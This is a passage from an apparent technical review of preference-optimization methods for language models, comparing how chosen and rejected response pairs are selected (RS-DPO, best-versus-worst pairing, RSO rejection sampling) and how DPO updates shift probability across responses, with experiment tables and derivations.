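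Another of their experiments shows roughly how noisy the win rates are. Setting $\tau = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.85$ requires a gap of 1.39, the same as $\tau = 1$ and $\eta = 0.80$. The two settings produced datasets of almost identical size (63,796 and 63,938 pairs), but win rates of 77.3% and 79.7%. A two-point difference on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one pairing rule is better than another.

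Khaki and colleagues also claim "stability and robustness" for RS-DPO when the quality of the reward model varies. To test this, they used 12,193 questions from WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset of long-form answers, and trained a second reward model on that dataset alone. This model was weaker than the first, which was trained on several datasets. Switching to it lowered the win rate of PPO from 69.8% to 65.2%, of best-of-16 fine-tuning from 71.0% to 68.2%, and of RS-DPO at $\eta = 0.85$ from 74.9% to 72.3%. RS-DPO had the highest win rate of the three with both reward models, but its win rate fell about as much as that of best-of-16 fine-tuning.

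The threshold $\eta$ mattered more than the reward model. With the better reward model, lowering $\eta$ from 0.85 to 0.80 cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%, below that of simple fine-tuning on the best responses. With the weaker model, the same change made almost no difference. A developer would have to reset the threshold for each reward model, because the same value selects different amounts of data. At 0.85, it kept 33,755 pairs with the better model and 11,458 with the weaker one, whose scores were closer together.

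The comparison with PPO is also weak because memory limits forced the researchers to run PPO with 8-bit versions of the policy and the reward model. "Stability" here means insensitivity to the scorer in a single round of training, so it is not evidence about what happens when the model samples and trains repeatedly.

### Best against worst with more samples

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that drawing more samples often doesn't produce better pairs when the best response is paired with the worst, even though it raises the expected score of the best one. They trained base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, after running their own SFT on the base versions. Each model generated between 5 and 200 responses to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. They then measured each model's win rate on the 805 questions in AlpacaEval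 2, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 45.2% with five samples and 46.9% with 20, but fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Its training loss kept falling as the number of samples rose. The Llama base model fluctuated without improving, and both Mistral models eventually declined.

To find out which end of the list was at fault, Xiao and colleagues treated the 200 scores for each prompt as roughly normal and picked seven responses: the lowest, the highest, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets per model and trained 84 models in all. These are the win rates when the chosen response was the highest-scoring of the 200:

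| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| 2 SD below the mean | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| 1 SD below | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| At the mean | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| 1 SD above | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| 2 SD above | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

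For all four models, using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean gave better results than using the lowest-scoring one, by between 0.7 and 5 points. For Llama instruct, any choice between that point and the mean worked about equally well. Results were worst when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. Still, 83 of the 84 trained models finished above their starting point and the other was only 0.2 points below it, so a bad pairing rule mostly just made the improvement smaller.

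Xiao and colleagues blame overfitting. The extremes of a large sample are outliers, and a model can learn to tell them apart without learning anything that generalises. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which fits this explanation. Their mathematical argument is less convincing. They insert the reward model's scores into the DPO loss and conclude that a large gap leaves little to learn. But the loss contains the policy's implicit rewards, which start at zero however far apart the scores are. The learning signal fades early only if the policy quickly learns to separate the two responses. That could well happen if the worst of 200 responses is garbled or in the wrong language, but they show no examples.

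The problem disappears with few samples. The eight example scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.16. Two standard deviations below the mean is therefore −1.7, and the response nearest to that is the worst one, at −1.8. But the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is, on average, 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues propose rejecting the lowest-scoring of five random samples and choosing the highest-scoring of all the samples drawn. Under this rule, going from 5 to 200 samples steadily improved three of the models, while Llama instruct improved up to 100 and then slipped slightly. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below, but the table shows that the rejected response's exact position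 isn't critical for most of the models. Developers who draw four or five samples and pair the best with the worst are already in the safe range.

### Chosen quality and rejected quality

If the rejected response only needs to be clearly worse, most of the benefit of extra samples must come from a better chosen response. Pan and colleagues tested this. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and gathered five existing responses to each prompt, none of them sampled from that model for the experiment. A reward model ranked the five as best, high, medium, low and worst. In one set of runs, they kept the best response as chosen and varied the rejected response, and in another, they kept the worst as rejected and varied the chosen response. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 12.7%.

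| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best / high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response kept the win rate between 33.6% and 36.5%, even though the average reward of the rejected responses varied by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen ones. The pattern was much weaker on other benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, rose only from 79.3% with low-quality chosen responses to 80.4% with the best.

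Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between it and a fixed rejected one, so Pan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. With the gap held nearly constant, improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points when the gap was large and 7.1 when it was small. When they changed only the rejected responses, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8. They report larger gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from another comparison of gaps, but the chosen responses in that comparison also differed in quality.

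Pan and colleagues cite the RS-DPO experiments as support, interpreting them as showing similar results for best-against-worst and best-against-random pairs. That is fair for AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench, however, the model trained on best-against-random pairs scored 5.07, below both the model trained on best-against-worst pairs (5.34) and the SFT model before preference training.

The rejected response still matters. Even the smallest gap between chosen and rejected responses in these experiments was clear, and the results change when there is almost no gap. *Olmo 3* reports that a first attempt to improve an older dataset by generating its responses with better models gained nothing. The paper attributes this to all the responses having become so good that the chosen and rejected ones no longer differed meaningfully.

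### When DPO nearly becomes supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also analysed the case where the chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as human experts, and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. They proved that DPO then does nearly the same thing as SFT on the chosen responses.

The argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, where $m$ is the margin between the implicit rewards:

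$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

When the margin is small, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. Take the constant $\tfrac12$ first. The rejected response is a sample from the policy, so the average of its gradient term is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

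The upward and downward pushes on the policy's own samples cancel out, and only the push towards the chosen responses remains. The $\tfrac{m}{4}$ part contributes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, plus a small correction. Altogether, training approximately minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

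The first term is the SFT loss. SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses reached 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO reached 37.6% with those responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. With Open Assistant 2 data, SFT reached 18.7% and DPO 19.0%. Scores on the four other benchmarks differed by less than a point.

The approximation is exact at the first step, when every margin is zero, and gets worse as margins grow. It also requires the rejected response to be an ordinary sample from the policy. If a scorer picks the worst of eight, the rejected responses no longer follow the policy's distribution, the cancellation fails, and the gradient pushes the policy away from whatever its worst answers have in common. The theorem therefore covers data in which experts supply the good answers and the model supplies typical ones, but not on-policy rejection sampling, where the scorer selects both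 responses.

This may explain why imitating the best responses worked so well for Pan and colleagues and so unevenly in the RS-DPO experiments. Pan and colleagues' best responses came from outside the model and could teach it something new. Khaki and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on its own best of 16 responses, which didn't improve results on Anthropic's prompts and improved them moderately on WebGPT questions. With the same prompts and best responses, adding the worst responses as the rejected ones raised the AlpacaEval result on Anthropic's prompts from 60.2% to 72.5%.

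### Mixing in the model's own responses

Pan and colleagues then replaced part of the outside data. For 10% or 20% of the UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They paired it with the original chosen response, labeled whichever of the two scored higher as chosen, and dropped the original rejected response.

With good outside data, using 10% of such pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, higher than any result in their table of fixed pairs. Using 20% gave 39.2%. The GSM8K score rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. With poor outside data, using 10% raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%.

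Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies good chosen responses but can't make up for bad ones. Changing a tenth of the pairs gained almost five points, which supports using on-policy data. The cause of the gain is less clear, because under the procedure they describe, the model's response becomes the chosen one whenever it scores higher. Some prompts may therefore have gained a better chosen response as well as an on-policy one. Pan and colleagues also didn't test shares above 20%, so the experiment can't show where the instability they warn of would begin.

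### Whether a model's own best answer limits what it learns

If the chosen response matters most, a model that learns only from its own samples may be unable to get much better than the best of them. Pan and colleagues call it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. They support this with their formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss, which equals the distribution of chosen responses when the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$.

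Developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less, though, which can make a policy much better on average than its chosen responses. Suppose the reference model gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and the good one makes up 60% of the chosen responses. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the good answer 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the ratio between chosen and rejected frequencies to the tenth power, so the good answer's share becomes 98%.

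Real models can go beyond their best examples, because learning about one response changes the probability of others. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed this with a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word becoming a heading. The model had learned to prefer more headings and went far beyond any example. This is evidence against a cap, but it is also a clear case of a model learning a surface cue and overdoing it.

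In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers. For each of 50,000 prompts, they used a single answer from the model as chosen and an answer from a related 3-billion-parameter model as rejected. They didn't select among samples, so the chosen answers were no better than what the model already produced. DPO still raised the model's average over eight benchmarks slightly, from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same chosen answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

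They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues used, to prefer answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 over those from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The 3-billion-parameter model was about as good as the Tülu model, averaging 57.5 against 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Training raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached when trained on data from much stronger models. Across 21 such datasets, the benefit of widening the quality gap between paired responses levelled off once the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale. The benefit of better chosen responses levelled off once they were as good as those of the model being trained.

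The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues saw their large effect on AlpacaEval 2, where scores also varied most in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, from 15.8% when the chosen answers came from a weak model to 36.1% when they came from a better one. Both found that the source of the chosen response made less difference on mathematics. So a model can probably improve by training on its own best answers, but better answers from elsewhere could help it more in open-ended conversation. Better answers can also do harm, as when Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those of its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions, and training on these pairs made the Tülu model worse.

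Outside pairs also carry a risk that a model's own samples mostly avoid. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose the first uses some stylistic feature in a fraction $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who sees only this feature can guess the labels with accuracy

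$$\frac12 + \frac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model supplies every chosen response and uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, while another supplies every rejected response and uses them in 20%. The presence or absence of bullet points then correctly predicts whether a response was chosen 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because it repeats the same cue. Curci and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo2-1B-SFT on responses from many models, ranked by a judge, and its average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. Training it on responses from fixed pairs of models instead changed that score by −0.1 points on average. Geng and colleagues had found the two kinds of data equally good for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and neither paper establishes why the results differ.

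If one model writes both responses, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal before selection, and this source of bias disappears, but the scorer's own bias remains. If it gives long answers higher scores, picking the best and worst of eight will make length predict the label. Selection by a judge also had this effect in the *Olmo 3* data, where chosen responses tended to be longer and the difference exceeded 500 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs. The developers controlled for length and found that later reinforcement learning progressed more reliably when it started from the resulting DPO model.

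## Sampling from the ideal policy by statistical rejection

Rules such as best against worst choose responses by their scores alone. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues at Google (2023) tried instead to derive the choice from the training objective. They treat preference training as estimating the ideal policy $\pi^*$ from preference pairs, and argue that the best pairs for this are sampled from $\pi^*$ itself. Public preference datasets contain responses from other models, and even samples from the SFT model come from a distribution other than $\pi^*$.

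Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, so statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO) applies rejection sampling to responses from the SFT model. The accepted responses follow the policy that would be ideal if a reward model's scores were correct.

### The acceptance rule

Let $r$ be the reward model's score and $\pi_r$ the ideal policy for that score. With the SFT model as the reference, the solution of the KL-regularised objective gives

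$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This ratio measures how much more often the target policy produces a response than the SFT model does. It is largest for the highest-scoring response, where it equals $M = \exp(r_{\max}/\beta)/Z(x)$. RSO accepts each sample with a probability equal to its ratio divided by $M$:

$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

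The $Z(x)$ term has cancelled. The probability of drawing a response and then accepting it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times the acceptance probability, or $\pi_r / M$. Since $M$ is the same for every response to the prompt, the accepted responses follow the distribution $\pi_r$.

The true maximum score is unknown, so Liu and colleagues use the highest score among the candidates. They sample 64 responses to each prompt and accept each with the probability above. They then remove the accepted responses, recompute the maximum among the rest and repeat until they have accepted eight. Each pass accepts at least one response, because the best remaining candidate has an acceptance probability of 1. The eight responses form four pairs, and the reward model labels the better response in each.

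Their reward model was a pairwise ranking model, so they had to turn comparisons into scores. They compared every candidate with one baseline response from the SFT model and used the log-odds of winning as the score. A candidate with a 90% chance of beating the baseline scores $\log 9$, about 2.2, and one with an 80% chance scores $\log 4$, about 1.4. Using a single baseline takes about 63 comparisons per prompt, while comparing every pair of candidates would take 2,016. They estimated that sampling and ranking took less than 10% of the total training time.

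### β as trust in the scorer

The table gives first-pass acceptance probabilities for the eight example scores from the discussion of pairing rules.

| Score | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 0.0003 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | about 0 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | about 0 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | about 0 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| −0.4 | about 0 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
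| −1.8 | about 0 | 0.0004 | 0.46 |

As $\beta$ grows, all the acceptance probabilities approach 1 and the accepted responses become ordinary samples from the SFT model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, each pass accepts only the best remaining candidate, so the first $k$ accepted responses are the $k$ highest-scoring ones. With $k = 1$, this is best-of-N. Liu and colleagues therefore describe what most of the field calls rejection sampling as a special case of their algorithm.

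A smaller $\beta$ also magnifies the effect of scoring mistakes. Suppose the reward model overrates a response by 0.5. As long as that response doesn't become the new maximum, the mistake multiplies its acceptance probability by $\exp(0.5/\beta)$, which is 1.1 when $\beta = 5$, 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.05$. A developer with a less accurate reward model should therefore use a larger $\beta$, which keeps the accepted responses closer to the SFT model's own distribution.

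The reward model in these experiments matched human labels on 73% of held-out comparisons of summaries and 70% of those of dialogue responses. Some of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people, who agree with each other only about 70% of the time, according to work cited by Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Still, $\pi_r$ is the ideal policy only according to this model. Liu and colleagues tried four values (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), and 0.5 worked best on summaries. They measured win rate with the same reward model that had selected the data, so the result is weak evidence about true quality.

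Unlike best-against-worst pairing, RSO mostly compares good answers with other good answers. If a developer draws one RSO pair from the eight example responses at $\beta = 0.5$, it almost never includes the response scoring −1.8, which best-against-worst pairing always uses. Xiao and colleagues found that their models improved least when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one, which is some evidence against RSO's approach. Liu and colleagues did not test best-against-worst pairs, so their experiments don't show which approach is better.

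### Experiments on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues trained T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They compared three sources of pairs: the original human-labelled dataset, random samples from the SFT model, and samples accepted by RSO. The ranking model, which had 11 billion parameters, labelled the pairs from the last two sources.

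The table shows results with the DPO loss. The AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L, compared each model's output with the reference text from the SFT data. Human raters saw the outputs of all three models side by side and picked the best. The human-rating figures are the share of cases in which a majority picked each model.

| Source of pairs | Summaries, AI judge | Summaries, people | Dialogue, AI judge | Dialogue, people |
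|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled dataset | 67.7% | 21% | 24.0% | 15% |
| SFT samples | 69.0% | 10% | 39.6% | 22% |
| RSO samples | 71.9% | 48% | 41.0% | 31% |

RSO came first in every column. The researchers also tried two versions of the hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough. The AI judge ranked the sources in the same order with all three losses and on both tasks. The benefit carried over to news articles when the researchers used a reward model trained only on Reddit summaries.

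On dialogue, however, most of the improvement came before any rejection sampling. Switching from the human-labelled dataset to plain SFT samples raised the win rate, as scored by an AI judge, by 13 to 16 points, depending on the loss. Rejection sampling then added 1.4 to 2.6 points. The large gain from the switch supports training on a model's own responses, but the switch also changed the prompts and replaced human labels with the ranking model's, so the source of the responses may not explain all of the gain.

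The second step is a cleaner comparison because both sets of pairs had the same labeller and prompts. Even there, RSO had 64 candidates to choose from and the plain version only eight. When Liu and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among all 64 SFT samples for summaries, matching winners against winners, the win rate reached 71.1%, compared with 71.9% for RSO. The 0.8-point gap is hard to interpret because the paper gives two win rates, 69.0% and 68.5%, for what appears to be the same model trained on SFT samples. Much of RSO's advantage over plain sampling may therefore come from comparing more high-scoring responses, which a tournament also does, rather than from matching a particular distribution.

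Human raters supported rejection sampling more strongly, preferring the RSO summaries more than four times as often as those from the model trained on plain SFT samples. Unlike the AI judge, they preferred the model trained on the human-labelled dataset to the one trained on SFT samples. The differences were smaller on a five-point quality scale, where the summaries averaged 4.02 for RSO, 3.84 for the human-labelled dataset and 3.74 for SFT samples.

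With an 11-billion-parameter policy, RSO's lead over plain SFT samples shrank to 0.4 points on summaries, where all three models won at least 85% of comparisons. On dialogue, the lead grew to 3.5 points.

Xiong and colleagues reran RSO on a 3-billion-parameter model and found a small advantage over DPO. A larger reward model, used as a proxy for human judgement, preferred RSO's answers 54% of the time. GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts and chose RSO 36 times and DPO 30 times, with 34 ties, a difference that could easily be chance. RSO's answers were also longer on average, at 275 against 241 for DPO, which may have affected both comparisons. The DPO model had already been trained on responses from a model closely related to its own starting point. The small gap therefore fits the Google results, in which rejection sampling added little once the pairs came from the SFT model.

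### Whether estimation needs samples from the ideal policy

Liu and colleagues argue from maximum likelihood, the standard method for choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. They say DPO is a proper maximum-likelihood estimate of $\pi^*$ only if the pairs come from $\pi^*$. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes RSO the same way.

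The argument is too strong as stated. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of a label given the two responses. How often each pair appears in the dataset doesn't depend on the parameters being estimated, so it drops out of the maximisation. DPO maximises the likelihood of the labels regardless of who wrote the responses. With unlimited data covering every response, and a model flexible enough to represent the true rewards, any mix of pairs leads to the same estimate. The mix then affects only how much data the estimate needs.

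Real models are not that flexible, so the source of the pairs matters. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO finds the model's closest possible fit to the true rewards, with each kind of comparison weighted by its frequency in the data. If no exact fit exists, different frequencies produce different policies.

Their example has three responses, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. The policy starts by giving all three responses the same probability. Raising the parameter makes the middle response more likely and the best one less likely. Suppose nearly every comparison is between the middle response and the worst. The middle one usually wins, so DPO raises the parameter, and the best response loses probability even though it never lost a comparison. With $\beta = 1$, its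 probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 1 to 0.85.

Sampling the pairs from the ideal policy avoids this failure. About two-thirds of the informative comparisons are then between the best and the middle response, and training raises the best response's probability to 52%. Pairs from the starting policy do nearly as well, reaching 48%. In this example the harm comes from a badly skewed dataset, and either kind of sampling prevents it. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose keeping the pairs and adding variables to the DPO loss.

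A weaker version of the Google team's argument still holds. If a model can't fit every comparison, it makes sense to concentrate the data on responses that a good policy would give. Pan and colleagues similarly argue that without high-reward responses in the pairs, the data may not show which responses deserve high rewards, and DPO has no direct signal to make them more likely. Neither argument requires samples from exactly $\pi^*$. *PILAF* (2025), also drawing on a statistical analysis, instead recommends centring sampling on the current policy, with one variant shifted towards the responses this policy favours and another shifted away from them.

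RSO's best settings also depart from the theory. The derivation uses the same $\beta$ in the ideal policy and the DPO loss, but Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for sampling and 0.05 in the loss. Training with this loss therefore targets a policy far more concentrated on high-scoring responses than the one the pairs were sampled from.

### How far the samples can move from the SFT model

RSO can also miss its target distribution when the number of candidates is limited. Xiong and colleagues consider a prompt for which the best response scores 1 point above a typical one. If $\beta = 0.1$, the rule accepts about one sample in 22,000. RSO still returns eight responses from 64 candidates because it lowers the maximum after every pass, but these are roughly the eight highest-scoring candidates rather than a sample from $\pi_r$.

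Keeping eight of 64 samples limits how far selection can shift the data. A response can become at most eight times as common as it was among the candidates, so the KL divergence of the selected distribution from the candidate distribution is at most $\log 8$, or 2.1 nats. Xiong and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can move a policy more than 25 nats from its starting point. The candidates also don't quite follow the SFT model's distribution, because Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

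Xiong and colleagues get closer to the target policy in steps, each using a smaller $\beta$ and starting from the previous step's result. With enough steps, the acceptance rate in each stays above 37%. Their multi-step version beat DPO in 63% of comparisons, compared with 54% for ordinary RSO, and its answers were no longer than DPO's.

RSO data is therefore on-policy only in a loose sense. Every response comes from the starting model, and selection shifts the mix towards a policy that hasn't been trained yet. In the tests, RSO drew no new samples as the policy changed. Xiong and colleagues class it as offline for a different reason: it collects no new human feedback during training.

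Staying close to the starting point may help. Tang and colleagues trained 770-million-parameter models, the same size as T5-large, on pairs written by a much better policy, the final one from an online training run. The trained models improved only slightly on the SFT model and stayed far below the policy that had written their data, which is evidence against the idea that the best data comes from a policy near the ideal. Pairs worked better when one response came from the SFT model and the other from an early checkpoint of the online run. The comparison with RSO is indirect because Tang and colleagues used a different loss from DPO, but their results suggest that high-scoring responses are most useful when the model in training could plausibly have written them. RSO guarantees this by drawing every candidate from that model's starting point.

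## How the source of a pair changes a training step

A DPO step changes the probabilities of many responses besides the two in the pair. The size of these side effects depends partly on how likely the model was to write the rejected response, which is one reason to expect on-policy pairs to make training steadier. Similarity between the two responses also matters, and it can offset this advantage of on-policy pairs.

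### The DPO gradient

For one pair with margin $m$ and learning rate $\eta$, the gradient used earlier to compare DPO with SFT changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight of the pair. Every margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12, and one with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The ranking is by implicit reward, so the margin can be positive even when the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, as long as training has narrowed that gap.

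A training step pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, and neither push depends directly on who wrote the text. The source matters because it affects how probable the response already is, which changes the effect of the push.

The model computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for every possible next token, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A unit gradient step that reduces the log-probability of a rejected token $l$ lowers that token's logit by $1 - p_l$ and raises every other logit by that token's own probability, so the logits of the most likely alternatives rise most. The rejected token's logit falls more when the token is unlikely. It falls by 0.999 if the token's probability was 0.1%, but only by 0.01 if it was 99%.

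### A toy example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, each with its own logit, and their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001. The table shows the probabilities after one unit step down on a single response. This step is far larger than a real one so that the effect is easy to see.

| Response | Before | Step down on D | Step down on B | Step down on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
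| A | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |

Response D resembles an off-policy rejected answer because the model would almost never write it. Lowering D's probability frees less than 0.001, yet A's probability rises by 0.08. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which were not in the training pair. If B was a good answer, the model is now less likely to give it, for reasons unrelated to its quality.

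Response B resembles an on-policy rejected answer. Lowering its probability raises A's even more, but about 91% of that gain comes from B. C still loses some probability, though less than before. When the rejected response is A, the most likely one, all the others gain probability.

A short calculation explains the pattern. For a very small step down on response $l$, another response $i$ gains probability only if

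$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_l$$

The threshold is 0.46 when the rejected response is D, 0.16 when it is B, and negative when it is A. At 0.46, only A gains probability. A more probable rejected response lowers the threshold, which makes the other responses less likely to lose probability. A more concentrated distribution raises the sum of squares and therefore the threshold, so more responses lose probability.

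### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). They proved that in a simple classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer, a training step against one option always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other option. When the distribution is sharply peaked on one option, nearly all the others become less likely. Language models usually have such peaked distributions, because only a few of their many thousands of possible tokens make sense at any point.

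Off-policy rejected responses are likely to have low probability under the policy. On-policy ones tend to be more probable, so Ren and Sutherland expect them to do less harm.

To look for squeezing in language models, they took 5,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions, and random strings of words.

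During SFT, the probability of the chosen response rose steadily. During DPO on the original pairs, the probabilities of almost all the tracked responses eventually fell, including that of the chosen one. The probability of the rejected response fell faster, so the margin between the two kept growing.

The missing probability had moved to the model's most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the chosen response, and the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, or passes through the data. These tokens do not necessarily make a good answer, and the researchers suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why some models repeat phrases after DPO. The decline in probability was also faster after longer SFT, which fits the toy calculation, since longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected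 response less likely.

These experiments support the mechanism, but they do not test on-policy DPO. Ren and Sutherland left that to future work because a fixed set of probe responses is hard to use when the training responses keep changing. Their evidence about on-policy data comes from the theory and from a 50-option classifier. In the classifier, reducing the probability of a likely option left most others almost unchanged, while reducing that of a very unlikely option lowered every option except the most likely one. They also suspect that on-policy sampling has benefits unrelated to squeezing.

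Their remedy tests more directly whether the rejected response's probability matters. Before DPO, they ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. This teaches the model to give worse answers, but DPO then makes those answers less likely again. They used Qwen1.5-1.8B and compared the result with ordinary SFT followed by the same DPO training.

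| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards, although the two judges gave different estimates of how much. With about 1,000 comparisons, the 51.5% result could be chance. The comparisons also excluded degenerate responses, which the baseline produced more often. Both models trained on the same off-policy pairs, so the source of the pairs cannot explain the difference. Making answers the model didn't write more probable before DPO may give some of the expected benefit of on-policy data.

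Sampling from the current policy does not remove the problem entirely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws new responses in every iteration. It derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update, which suggests that lowering the probability of freshly sampled responses can still do harm.

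### The instability of DPO

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different calculation. It identifies three problems with DPO: the probability of the rejected response drops drastically, the push on the chosen response fades until training only suppresses the rejected one, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset.

Their argument compares the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

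$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

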